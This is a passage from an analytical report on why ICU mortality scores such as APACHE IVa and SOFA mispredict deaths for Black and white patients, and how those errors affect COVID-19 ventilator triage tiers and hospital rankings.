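An equation reflects death rates in the hospitals and years its data came from. When treatment improves, fewer patients die at each score and the SMR falls, a change known as calibration drift. APACHE IV dates from 2006, and the eICU data from 2014 and 2015. *Changes in hospital mortality for United States intensive care unit admissions* (Zimmerman, Kramer and Knaus, 2013) reported that death rates for particular diseases had been falling in American hospitals for two decades. Drift is therefore a good explanation for why APACHE IVa predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group.

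Moving an equation to another country can produce the opposite error. In *Comparison of outcome from intensive care admission after adjustment for case mix*, Pappachan, Millar and colleagues applied APACHE III to 12,793 patients treated in 17 general ICUs in southwest England between 1993 and 1995. The score ranked patients by risk about as well as in the American development study, with an AUROC of 0.89, but 23% more patients died than it predicted (SMR 1.23). In 11 of the 17 units, the SMR was significantly above 1. The researchers suggested that care was worse than in the United States or that the equation did not fit British patients, but their data can't separate these explanations. Unrecorded test results, which lower predicted risks, could also have contributed.

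It is not safe to assume that drift affects all groups equally, though Sarkar and colleagues' argument that it should is plausible. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked the performance of surgical complication models over ten years. The hospital readmission model became less accurate overall, while its racial gaps stayed about the same. But the calibration of the model for pneumonia after surgery deteriorated more for men than for women, which happened to narrow the gap between them.

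Drift can differ between groups because treatment improves faster for some diseases than for others. Suppose that, since an equation was published, better treatment has cut deaths from sepsis by 40% and all other deaths by 10%. If sepsis accounts for 30% of predicted deaths in one group and 15% in another, their SMRs will be 0.81 and 0.86, even if doctors treat both groups equally well.

In eICU, unequal drift by diagnosis probably can't explain much of a 12% gap in SMR, because Black and white patients were admitted for similar reasons. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested SOFA on 111,885 admissions of Black and white patients to 118 eICU hospitals. The reasons for admission differed most in metabolic and hormonal disorders, which accounted for 7.0% of Black patients' admissions and 4.0% of white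 patients'. There could, however, be larger differences within these broad categories.

A year-by-year audit would test for drift more directly. A gap caused by drift should be absent in patients from the development period and grow afterwards. The 1995 study found no racial gap in what appear to be APACHE III's development patients. This fits the pattern, but the study was too small to establish it.

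### Chronic abnormalities scored as acute illness

APACHE and SOFA award points for how far a measurement is from normal, rather than from the patient's usual level. Creatinine, for example, rises when the kidneys suddenly fail, which is dangerous, but it is also permanently high in people with chronic kidney disease.

This could inflate Black patients' scores for two reasons. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that Black patients have higher average creatinine than white patients with equivalent kidney function. Black patients are also more likely to have kidney disease, which was recorded in the history of 20.4% of Black patients and 11.9% of white patients in the eICU sample. *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence for SOFA, finding that leaving creatinine out of the score reduced its racial miscalibration.

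Nobody appears to have run the same test on APACHE IVa, but a rough calculation shows how much creatinine might explain. Suppose the equation overstates the odds of death by 50% for every patient with chronic kidney disease and is right for everyone else. A patient with a true risk of 10% would have a predicted risk of 14.3%. With the shares of kidney disease found in eICU, the SMR would be 0.92 for Black patients and 0.95 for white patients, a gap of a little over 3%, or about a quarter of the gap in APACHE IVa. Predicted risks for patients with kidney disease would have to be about three times too high to produce the whole gap. Chronic kidney disease probably explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Even for SOFA, the racial difference remained when Miller and colleagues excluded patients on dialysis.

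The evidence on obesity fits Sarkar and colleagues' argument less well. They suggest that obese patients' results can make them look more acutely ill than they are, and note that Black and Hispanic Americans have a higher risk of obesity. For support, they cite *Severity of Illness Scores May Misclassify Critically Ill Obese Patients* (Deliberato and colleagues, 2018), which compared 1,258 obese patients with 769 patients of normal weight at one teaching hospital. All of the patients had laboratory results from between three days and a year before admission, so the researchers could measure how far each patient had moved from their own baseline.

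At the same severity score, the obese patients had moved slightly further from baseline. Their white cell counts had changed by 0.8 thousand per microlitre more, and their creatinine and urea by slightly more. If a larger change means a more serious acute illness, the score understates how ill obese patients are. It would then predict too few deaths in a group with more obesity, but in eICU it predicted too many.

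In an abstract from the *Tenth International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine for Latin America*, Chaves, Deliberato and colleagues (2019) tested APACHE IV and OASIS on 108,402 American patients and found that calibration worsened as body mass index rose. But adding body mass index to the equations improved them only slightly, so obesity probably contributes little to the racial gap.

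The best test of the baseline explanation would be to extend Deliberato and colleagues' method from weight to race. An auditor could recalculate each patient's points from the change since an earlier laboratory result and check whether the racial gap shrinks. The main drawback is that the test could include only patients with earlier results, who tend to have already been under a hospital's care.

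### Faulty readings and missing tests

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood from light passed through a finger. In some patients it shows a safe level when a blood sample would show a dangerous one. Researchers call this occult or hidden hypoxaemia, and usually define it as a true oxygen saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading of 92–96%. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, a study of COVID-19 patients, found it in 18.3% of Black patients, 20.9% of Hispanic patients and 13.0% of white patients. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, which drew on five databases with 87,971 patients, also found racial differences in accuracy, and linked hidden hypoxaemia to later organ failure and death.

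Skin colour may not be the whole reason. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* graded the skin colour of 579 surgical patients directly instead of inferring it from race, and found no clinically significant association between skin colour and oximeter error. Average errors differed between races by less than one percentage point. This is somewhat reassuring about typical readings, but a minority of patients can have large errors even when the average error is small.

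APACHE III measures oxygen from arterial blood samples, so a faulty oximeter can affect it only indirectly. If the oximeter reading looks safe, staff may not take a sample, and the score will count the missing result as normal. SOFA is more vulnerable because researchers often substitute the oximeter reading when there is no blood sample. *PaO2/FiO2 and SpO2/FiO2 ratios revisited* notes that hidden hypoxaemia can inflate the resulting measure of lung function, particularly in patients with darker skin. In both cases, the patient looks healthier than they are and the predicted risk is too low.

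One possible sign of this in Miller and colleagues' data is that Black patients had a median of 0 points for breathing and white patients had 1, although lung disease was a slightly more common reason for admission among Black patients. But if faulty readings had hidden many Black patients' lung failure, Black patients should have died more often than white patients with the same breathing points, and the study found no significant difference. Its main result, lower mortality among Black patients with the same total score, also held when the researchers included only patients with arterial samples.

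Missing tests can make predicted risks too low if the results would have been abnormal, or too high if doctors skipped the tests because patients looked well, as may have happened in Modenesi and colleagues' low-risk subgroup.

In Japan, predictions that were too low seem to have been the bigger problem. *Impact of missing values* (Hayakawa, Uchino and colleagues, 2024) studied APACHE III in 61,357 patients at 57 ICUs. As the number of missing measurements rose, predicted risks became too low and standardized mortality ratios (SMRs) rose. ICUs that more often lacked results for blood gases, albumin, glucose or bilirubin also had higher SMRs.

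Unequal testing could create a similar gap between racial groups, but there is little sign of a large racial difference in laboratory testing within ICUs. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, examined 23,426 patients in MIMIC-III and adjusted for severity and other patient characteristics. Laboratory testing showed no consistent racial pattern, but staff recorded vital signs less often for Black patients on the first day:

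| Average number of readings in the first 24 hours | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| Oxygen saturation | 30.6 | 28.8 |
| Temperature | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Haematocrit | 2.75 | 2.49 |

APACHE uses the worst value of the day, which is more likely to be missed when there are fewer readings. This would lower Black patients' scores, but only slightly. Even if successive readings were unrelated, the highest of 12 would on average exceed the highest of 10 by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Shi and colleagues included only patients with an arterial line, a tube that makes it easy to take blood samples, so differences in testing may be larger among other patients.

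Studies of other settings and tests also have mixed results. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* found that Black patients in two hospitals' emergency departments were less likely than white patients to receive many types of test. When the researchers matched patients on clinical characteristics, the differences narrowed or reversed, though many remained significant. *Potential source of bias in AI models* studied 15,601 ICU patients with sepsis and found that Black patients had 19% higher odds of getting a lactate test on the first day. APACHE III does not use lactate, so that result is evidence only about doctors' general testing habits.

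Testing may matter more for age. Shi and colleagues found that older patients had laboratory tests less often, even after adjustment for severity. Less testing would lower older patients' scores and contribute to the excess of deaths among them, although a much more obvious cause is that SOFA gives no points for age.

A language barrier can distort the coma scale, which depends partly on conversation. Staff may rate an alert patient as confused because neither side understands the other. In the APACHE II example, losing two points for speech would raise the pneumonia patient's predicted risk from 35.5% to 42%. Such errors would make the score predict too many deaths among people who don't speak the hospital's main language. But Liu and colleagues found more deaths than expected in this group, and Ellen and colleagues found no clear error. If the coma scale does overstate these patients' illness,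 something else must be offsetting the error. Recalculating the scores without the speech rating would show how large the effect is.

### Who gets into intensive care, and where

If hospitals admit one group of patients to intensive care at a lower level of illness, fewer of those patients will die. Less sick patients also get lower scores, so this causes a calibration error only when the score doesn't fully reflect the difference in illness. For example, doctors may admit patients for monitoring because of something the score doesn't include.

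Lower admission thresholds should reduce death rates on ordinary wards as well as in the ICU, because the moderately ill patients who move are sicker than most ward patients but less sick than most ICU patients. *Disparities of Care for African-Americans and Caucasians with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a study of over 40,000 patients at American veterans' hospitals, found a difference only in intensive care, where Black patients had 18% lower adjusted odds of dying within 30 days than white patients (interval 1% to 32%). On the wards, the odds were almost equal. This is weak evidence against different thresholds, since a small shift of patients might not have a detectable effect on the wards.

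Ashana and colleagues provide a better test because they also included patients outside the ICU. They studied 113,158 Black and white patients admitted to 27 hospitals with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. SOFA and LAPS2, a more accurate score based largely on laboratory tests, both still predicted too many deaths for Black patients and too few for white patients. Selection into intensive care therefore can't be the only cause of the gap, at least for these scores.

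Differences between the hospitals that treated Black and white patients are unlikely to explain the racial gap in eICU, because the gap remained when Miller and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital. Among patients with a SOFA score below 6, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died, an odds ratio of about 0.71. Within hospitals the gap was wider, with an odds ratio of 0.65. Black patients seem to have been treated in hospitals with slightly higher death rates, which would have concealed part of the difference. No one has yet made the same comparison for APACHE IVa, but it could be done with existing records from the same database.

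### What happens when a model moves between hospitals

A model can also mis-predict for a group at one hospital but not at another. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, tested this with eICU data. They fitted new logistic regressions instead of testing a published score. Each model used 14 measurements and patient characteristics from SAPS II, and they trained it on patients from one hospital and tested it at another. They took 1,631 patients from each of the ten hospitals with the most patients, then repeated the tests with hospitals pooled into four regions and 5,000 patients from each region.

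To measure fairness, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group with everyone else. They calculated the gap between the two groups in the false negative rate and in the calibration slope, ignoring which group did worse:

| Median across transfers | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 9.3 points | 4.0 points |
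| Gap in calibration slope | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Models from single hospitals made predictions that were too extreme, and pooling data across hospitals largely fixed this. Transferring a model between hospitals sometimes made it miss a larger share of deaths in the minority group than in the majority group, and sometimes the reverse. Singh and colleagues conclude that a model's overall accuracy doesn't reveal its errors within groups, and that pooling data doesn't remove them.

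The first conclusion is sound, but chance could account for much of the measured disparity. Suppose 18% of patients were in the minority group, as in Sarkar and colleagues' eICU sample, 6.5% of all patients died, and a model missed 30% of deaths in both groups. A sample of 1,631 patients would include only about 19 deaths in the minority group. Even with no real disparity, random variation would produce a median gap of about eight percentage points between the groups' measured miss rates. With 5,000 patients, the median gap would be between four and five points. Both gaps are close to what the study found.

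When a model moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap in false negative rates averaged 6.4 points, with an interval from −7.7 to 17.4, which includes zero. The researchers report a p-value of 0.00001, but their test treats 100 overlapping samples of the same patients as independent, so the p-value is not reliable evidence of a gap.

Singh and colleagues also used an algorithm that infers possible causal links from statistical patterns. It linked race directly to nine of the 14 inputs, including most of the vital signs and laboratory tests, and linked four of those nine directly to the hospital as well. This suggests how a score's error for one group could differ between hospitals. If a measurement reflects kidney disease among Black patients in one city and something else in another, a weight learned in the first city will be wrong in the second. These links aren't proof that this happened,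 but they indicate which measurements an auditor should examine first.

### Deaths the outcome counts or misses

APACHE predicts death in hospital, which depends on treatment decisions as well as illness. If patients in one group more often decline a ventilator or resuscitation, more of them will die at the same score. In Miller and colleagues' sample, 9.7% of white patients and 5.6% of Black patients had some limit on their treatment. If 25% of patients with limits and 7% of all others died, whatever their race, death rates would be 8.7% for white patients and 8.0% for Black patients, close to the actual 8.9% and 8.2%.

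Treatment limits could matter a good deal, although a severity score would already account for some of the extra deaths among patients with limits, because these patients are often sicker. When Miller and colleagues repeated their analysis using only patients who received full treatment, the racial difference was still significant. That check is imperfect because doctors and families often agree to limit treatment once a patient is clearly dying, so excluding these patients removes some deaths that the original illness caused.

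Hospitals also record fewer deaths when they transfer dying patients to a hospice or nursing home. Closing the gap in APACHE IVa would take 163 more deaths among Black patients, about one in 86 of those who left hospital alive. Early discharge of dying patients could produce a gap of that size if it were more common among Black patients than white patients. But Hermsen et al. and Bradley et al. counted transfers to hospice as deaths and still found lower mortality among Black patients. The veterans' study counted all deaths within 30 days and found the same in its ICUs.

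A longer follow-up can change the result for other groups. In Secombe and colleagues' Australian study, Indigenous patients' excess adjusted odds of death were about twice as large over 12 months as in hospital. Chronic illness and care after discharge have more time to affect deaths over a year. An auditor with access to a death register should calculate SMRs for several periods, using an equation fitted to each. If the gap appears only for deaths in hospital, discharge practices are a likely cause.

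### Age, chronic illness and the development data

Black patients in eICU were almost eight years younger than white patients on average. Because SOFA ignores age, this difference accounts for an important part of its racial gap. In the Chicago hospitals studied by Hermsen and colleagues, the SMR for Black patients was 0.77 times that for white patients when the prediction used SOFA alone, and 0.86 times when it also used age. Age therefore explained about two-fifths of the gap in Chicago and a little over a quarter in the St. Louis hospitals.

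APACHE IVa already includes age, so age can explain its racial gap only if the age points are too small. They may be, since Liu and colleagues found that APACHE IVa under-predicted mortality for the oldest patients relative to others. If so, a younger group would have a lower SMR. Comparing Black and white patients within narrow age bands would show how much this contributes to the gap.

Sarkar and colleagues suggest that age may also matter because Black and Hispanic patients were younger, so they may have had less chronic disease and a better chance of surviving the same acute illness. Miller and colleagues' figures from the same database contradict this for Black patients, whose average score on the Charlson index, a standard measure of chronic illness, was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for white patients. Black patients more often had heart, kidney and hormonal disease, and less often had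 cancer or blood disorders. After adjustment for age, the Charlson index and diagnosis, SOFA still over-predicted for Black patients relative to white patients.

Under-representation in the development data is a common but incomplete explanation for group errors. If the score's inputs had the same relationship with death in every group, an equation fitted only to white patients would be calibrated for everyone. If the relationship differs, adding more Black patients moves the predictions towards their death rate, but patients with identical inputs still get the same prediction whatever their group. Suppose 8% of Black patients and 10% of white patients with identical inputs die. An equation fitted to data that are 15% Black predicts 9.7% for both groups, for SMRs of 0.82 and 1.03. With equal numbers of each, it predicts 9%, for SMRs of 0.89 and 1.11. The error is now smaller for Black patients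 and larger for white patients, but the ratio between the SMRs is still 0.80.

More diverse data help when developers use them to find what the equation is missing. For example, a larger sample of Black patients might show that creatinine should count for less in people with chronic kidney disease. Sarkar and colleagues' call for more diverse development data is reasonable for this reason, but more diverse data alone would not have removed the gap.

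### Better care or a biased score

None of these causes clearly explains the whole gap in APACHE IVa, and all of them compete with the possibility that care differed. An SMR combines the two:

SMR = (observed deaths ÷ deaths expected under standard care) × (deaths expected under standard care ÷ predicted deaths)

The first factor measures the effect of care and the second measures the error in the score. An audit observes only their product. Each row below would produce the same ratio between the SMRs of Black and white patients:

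| | Effect of care, Black ÷ white | Score error, Black ÷ white | SMR, Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal care | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Better care for Black patients | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Worse care for Black patients | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

A good deal of other research supports Sarkar and colleagues' judgement that Black patients probably did not receive better care. *The impact of ethnic background on ICU care and outcome in sepsis* cites several studies that found disparities in critical care, particularly for African American patients, though it notes that recent results conflict. If Black patients in eICU did receive worse care, the SMRs understate the score's error.

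Separating the two factors requires information that the score doesn't use. An auditor can follow Obermeyer and colleagues and compare how ill patients from each group are at the same score. If Black patients had less severe illness on independent measurements taken before treatment began, the score would be at fault. If they were equally ill and still died less often, the auditor would have to look at treatment, for instance at records of how soon patients received antibiotics or how long they waited for a bed.

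A clinical trial that gives every patient the same treatment protocol offers another check. It removes some differences in care, so a racial gap that persists is more likely to come from the score. However, trial participants are not typical patients, and few trials include enough deaths in minority groups to measure the gap.

Miller and colleagues argue that, for rationing, ensuring equity matters more than understanding the cause. That is reasonable for a hospital that needs a rule within days, but the cause matters for a lasting correction. If more patients in a group die than predicted because they receive poor care, raising the group's predicted risks to match would make the poor care look normal.

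## What group errors do to triage and hospital rankings

Whether over-prediction harms a patient depends on how a hospital uses the score. The 300 patients in group B have a true risk of 15% but a predicted risk of 20%. An alarm set at 18% would get them extra help, but a rationing rule with the same cutoff would deny them ventilators. If a regulator compares hospitals by SMR, the over-prediction raises their hospital's expected deaths and makes its care look better than it was.

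Over-predicting risk could help patients with pneumonia. Bradley and colleagues note that those who reach intensive care late die more often, so a score that overstates a patient's risk might get them a bed sooner, though it might also send some patients to intensive care unnecessarily. SOFA understates the risk of old patients, which would favour them when ventilators are rationed but could leave them without help when the score is used to trigger an alarm.

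### How SOFA points became priority tiers

*Crisis Standards of Care & State of Alaska Support* (Alaska Department of Health and Social Services, 2021) defines crisis standards of care as guidelines for treating patients when a disaster leaves too few resources for normal care. The main aim in allocating ventilators and intensive care beds is usually to save the most lives. *Appendix E. Update Triage Protocol* (New Mexico Department of Health, 2021) gives priority to patients who are more likely to survive because of the treatment, even if others want it and could benefit.

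*Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, a review of the plans available in May 2020, found detailed public protocols from 26 states. According to CHEST, the American College of Chest Physicians, 58% of state protocols use SOFA as a core component. Miller and colleagues examined three systems that many hospitals and states had imitated:

| Priority | System A (Pennsylvania) | System B (New York) | System C (Maryland) |
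|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | SOFA 0–5 | SOFA 0–7 | SOFA 0–8 |
| 2 | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| 3 | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| 4 | 12 or more | – | 15 or more |

A severe shortage would limit ventilators and beds to patients in tier 1, while a mild one would exclude only the bottom tier. A patient with a score of 7 would therefore be treated in a severe shortage under systems B and C but not under system A.

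Many protocols use criteria besides SOFA. Systems A and C lower the priority of patients with serious chronic illness, and Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Idaho and Montana added points for cancer and other conditions likely to shorten a patient's life. *Winning the Lottery*, a simulation study of six protocols, found that all used SOFA but had different rules on age, pregnancy and priority for health workers.

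Sorting scores into tiers also discards information. Hermsen and colleagues tested New York's tiers on patients receiving life support, most of whom had COVID-19. The AUROC was 0.57 in the Chicago hospitals and 0.51, barely better than chance, in the St. Louis hospitals.

### Black and white patients in the same tier

Miller and colleagues applied the three systems to 111,885 eICU admissions, 16,688 of Black patients and 95,197 of white patients. They used the worst SOFA values from the 24 hours before and after admission to intensive care. In the top tier of every system, Black patients died less often than white patients:

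| System | White patients who died, top tier | Black patients who died, top tier | Odds ratio within hospitals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.65 (0.58–0.74) |
| B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 0.70 (0.64–0.78) |
| C | 5.7% | 4.6% | 0.73 (0.67–0.80) |

Within hospitals, Black patients in the bottom tier also had 21% to 35% lower odds of death than white patients, depending on the system. The pattern was less consistent between the bottom and top tiers. Before adjustment for hospital, 26.2% of Black patients and 23.8% of white patients with scores of 9 to 11 died (p = 0.06).

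Each system placed similar shares of Black and white patients in each tier. In system A, 66.9% of Black patients and 68.0% of white patients were in the top tier. An audit that only counted patients in each tier would have found almost no difference between the groups, although Black patients' lower death rate suggests that more of them belonged in the top tier. The rules on chronic illness had a larger effect on the counts, lowering the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients in system A.

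The gap varies across SOFA's six components. At the same kidney score, Black patients had lower odds of death than white patients (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.88–0.95), which fits the evidence on creatinine. At the same clotting score, their odds were higher (1.09, interval 1.01–1.16), so this component offsets some of the error. The other four showed no significant difference.

### How many patients the error would have moved down

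To estimate how many Black patients SOFA would wrongly exclude, Miller and colleagues raised the cutoffs for Black patients until those eligible for treatment had the same hospital-adjusted mortality as eligible white patients. This took about two points. The table gives the number of admissions that the change would have made eligible, as a share of all Black patients' admissions:

| System | Severe shortage | Intermediate shortage | Mild shortage |
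|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,601 (15.6%) | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) |
| B | 1,501 (9.0%) | 379 (2.3%) | – |
| C | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) | – |

The mild shortage affects the fewest people, but the 379 admissions are 57% of all Black patients' admissions that system A would have excluded.

These estimates are probably too high because they equalise average mortality across all eligible patients, including many far from the cutoff, which is the infra-marginality problem again. The 2,601 admissions in system A are of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7. The study's counts imply that 9.4% of these patients died, compared with 11.1% of white patients with the same scores. Among white patients, each extra point in this range raised the odds of death by roughly a third, so the difference in mortality corresponds to less than one SOFA point. Adjusting for hospital would widen the difference somewhat,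 but a two-point shift still looks too large. A one-point shift would add only the patients with a score of 6.

Ashana and colleagues, whose study of sepsis and respiratory failure included patients outside intensive care, made a similar estimate. In *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a Penn LDI blog post about the study, Ashana reports that SOFA would improperly exclude 9% of all Black patients from the top tier. These patients make up 81% of the Black patients in the lower tiers, so only about 11% of Black patients were in those tiers, compared with 33% under system A in eICU. Ashana calls the simulation "rudimentary", so the 81% suggests a large error but doesn't measure it precisely.

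### Patients with COVID-19

The eICU data are from 2014 and 2015, so they can't show what effect SOFA would have had during the pandemic. Two studies from the Yale New Haven hospitals examined patients admitted with COVID-19 between March and the start of August 2020. The studies cover largely the same patients, but their interpretations of the results differ.

In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues (2021) studied 2,320 patients. On the first day, 19.8% of Black patients and 13.5% of white patients reached a SOFA score of 6, the point at which many protocols lower a patient's priority. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, weight and chronic illness, Black patients had 49% higher odds than white patients of reaching that score (interval 11% to 99%). Hispanic patients did not have higher odds.

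That study didn't compare death rates, so it can't show whether the higher scores were wrong. The paper considers three explanations: SOFA may overstate Black patients' risk, COVID-19 may have affected them more severely, or they may have reached hospital later. It tentatively favours late arrival caused by discrimination, because Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid or no insurance did not have higher scores.

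Roy, Showstark and colleagues (2021) compared deaths among 2,554 patients in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*. Black patients had higher SOFA scores on average but a lower death rate, 11.0% compared with 14.5% for white patients. The researchers conclude that hospitals should not use SOFA to decide who gets care.

Age explains much of this apparent contradiction. The median age was 62 for Black patients and 75 for white patients. Among patients with a SOFA score below 6, Black patients had about half the odds of death (odds ratio 0.53, interval 0.36–0.79). Adjusting for age, sex, language, insurance and chronic illness raised the odds ratio to 1.17 (interval 0.76–1.79). The Yale data therefore give no sign that SOFA overstates risk for Black patients compared with white patients of the same age and background, though the interval is wide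 enough to include a modest error in either direction. In eICU, some over-prediction remained after a similar adjustment.

For a triage protocol, however, the unadjusted result is the relevant one. The Yale hospitals' protocol ignored age, so it would have given a 62-year-old and a 75-year-old with the same score the same priority and put younger Black patients at a disadvantage.

Studies also disagree about whether Black patients are more likely to end up in the lowest tiers. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed 498 intensive care patients at six Boston-area hospitals. The Massachusetts system placed 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of all others in the lowest tier (p = 0.046). Only 12 Black patients were in that tier, so the result is fragile. A study of two Florida hospitals, which Riviello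 and colleagues cite, found no racial difference in priority, but Miller and colleagues object that it did not compare survival within tiers. A sicker group would have more patients in the lower tiers even if the score were accurate, so a difference in priority doesn't prove that a score is wrong. When Riviello and colleagues compared scores with deaths, the AUROC was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients, and a Hosmer–Lemeshow test found no significant miscalibration in either group. But only 21 Black patients died, so the test could have missed a large error.

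### Whether anyone applied the tiers

Several states activated crisis standards, but there is little evidence that hospitals used SOFA tiers to decide who got a ventilator. Boone (2021) reported in *Stretched to the limits, Idaho health experts enact ‘crisis care standards’* that Idaho activated them for its northern hospitals in September 2021. According to the Moscow-Pullman Daily News (2021), the state extended them to every hospital ten days later, and individual hospital systems in Alaska and Montana had adopted similar measures.

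Hospitals can activate crisis standards without ranking patients, for example to change staffing, use other spaces as wards or postpone operations. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a US government review, found that nine states had declared crisis standards and that hospitals or hospital associations in 11 others had done so without state action. It concluded that triage of critical care resources "was never systematically required".

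The hospitals in the studies above fit this account. The Yale system approved its protocol but never activated it. The Boston hospitals scored their patients, then expanded capacity and had enough beds and ventilators. None of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated a protocol or ran out of ventilators.

The government review relied on public sources and state officials, so it could have missed decisions inside individual hospitals. Yale Daily News' *YNHHS researchers find racial disparities in one mechanism of assessing organ failure* (2021) reports that some other institutions did use SOFA to triage COVID-19 patients, but the Yale Daily News is a student newspaper. The numbers of wrongly excluded patients are therefore estimates of what the tiers would have done, not counts of people who lost a ventilator.

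Patients did go without care in less formal ways. ASPR TRACIE describes rural hospitals that could not transfer patients to larger ones, which led to delays and preventable deaths. In a later template for hospital plans, it adds that many providers had to make allocation decisions without clinical or institutional support.

### How states changed their plans

Massachusetts's triage guidelines of 7 April 2020 combined SOFA with points for chronic illness. Critics argued that this would penalise minority groups and disabled people, who have more chronic illness. On 20 April the state kept SOFA but replaced those points with a doctor's estimate of whether the patient would live more than one year or more than five. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2020) issued a further revision in October, which states that every patient should have equitable access to care from which they might benefit.

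Elsewhere, the pressure came from the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights, mainly over disability and age. The legal news site JD Supra reports that the office reached an agreement with Utah in August 2020, the fourth of its kind.

Hermsen and colleagues say that many states reduced or removed the role of age in their plans after guidance from the office. They argue that the guidance was not binding and that federal law allows more use of age than of race, sex or disability. Removing age may also have made racial errors worse, since adding it to SOFA narrowed the racial gap in their data.

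### Hospital rankings

When hospitals are compared by SMR, over-predicting deaths for one group makes the hospitals that treat many of its patients look better than they are. Sarkar and colleagues found SMRs for APACHE IVa of 0.67 for Black patients and 0.76 for white patients, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

Suppose two units provide equally good care and treat only Black and white patients. Black patients account for 80% of predicted deaths in unit X and 10% in unit Y. If the whole gap between the two SMRs is an error in the score, the units will have these results:

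| Per 100 predicted deaths | Unit X | Unit Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths, Black patients | 80 | 10 |
| Predicted deaths, white patients | 20 | 90 |
| Observed deaths, Black patients (× 0.67) | 53.6 | 6.7 |
| Observed deaths, white patients (× 0.76) | 15.2 | 68.4 |
| **SMR** | **0.69** | **0.75** |

Unit X appears to have 8% fewer deaths than unit Y for the same predicted risk, although its care is no better. The error could also hide poor care. If unit X's care became bad enough to raise its deaths by 9%, its SMR would rise only to unit Y's level. Nobody would see a reason to investigate, and unit X's patients, most of whom are Black, would be harmed.

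This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the whole gap is score error. If Black patients in eICU died less often because they received better care, and unit X provides that care, then unit X deserves its lower SMR. If worse care instead raised their deaths by 10%, two units that gave all their patients the care white patients received would have SMRs of 0.64 and 0.74.

Most pairs of hospitals differ less than units X and Y. If Black patients accounted for 30% of predicted deaths in one unit and 10% in another, the SMRs would be 0.73 and 0.75. Chance variation would usually be larger than that difference. Even for X and Y, distinguishing the two SMRs reliably would take about 2,000 deaths in each unit. The error therefore matters most for comparisons that pool several years or many hospitals, and for league tables that rank units without showing uncertainty intervals.

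### Research that matches patients by severity

The same error can bias studies that use a severity score to make groups comparable. Suppose researchers compare patients who did and did not receive a drug, and Black patients account for 40% of predicted deaths in the treated group and 10% in the untreated group. With the SMRs above, an ineffective drug would appear to reduce deaths by about 4%. Randomisation largely prevents this by giving the groups a similar racial make-up.

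Studies of racial disparities in care are more vulnerable to these errors because they compare patients by race. If APACHE IVa overstates Black patients' risk by 12% more than white patients', Black patients could receive care that raised their deaths by 10% and still appear to do slightly better than white patients with the same predicted risk. Miller and colleagues warn that their findings may affect the use of SOFA to describe expected mortality in racially diverse populations.

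### Scores compared with unaided judgement

The main argument for using scores in triage is that somebody has to choose between patients, and doctors without a rule may choose less fairly. Tolchin and colleagues criticise SOFA but expect that allocation without standard protocols would be "highly variable and inequitable".

There is some evidence that triage scores can save more lives than choosing at random. Riviello and colleagues simulated a ventilator shortage among 244 Boston patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone denied one would die. When 30 patients had to go without, using the Massachusetts score led to the simulated deaths of 8 patients who had actually survived, compared with a reported 23 under a lottery. The lottery figure looks too high, since the study's other results imply about 19, but the score still did much better. When 140 had to go without, the difference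 was small, with 76 such deaths under the score and 88 under the lottery (p = 0.06).

In that severe shortage, 44% of the Black patients and 29% of the others would have died because the score denied them a ventilator (p = 0.05). The lottery did not consistently help or harm any racial group. The Massachusetts score combined SOFA with doctors' assessments of long-term survival, so these results do not show how well SOFA would do alone. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, a review of 83 studies, found that most triage criteria had never been validated and those tested predicted death only modestly well.

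There is less evidence on doctors' unaided judgement, and a lottery is not a substitute for that judgement. The Swedish finding that doctors limited treatment more often for women than for men could reflect either bias or frailty that SAPS 3 missed. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, doctors who could override a biased algorithm enrolled only slightly more Black patients than they would have by following its scores alone.

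The change in Massachusetts allows a small comparison of chart records and doctors' estimates. When the Boston hospitals used recorded chronic illness, 3 of 35 Black patients (9%) and 14 of 129 white patients (11%) received the worst rating for long-term survival. After the switch to doctors' estimates of life expectancy, 9 of 44 Black patients (20%) and 26 of 169 white patients (15%) did. Neither racial difference is statistically significant, and the two periods had different patients. The figures don't support the idea that replacing a checklist with judgement made the system fairer, though they don't establish that the doctors were biased either.

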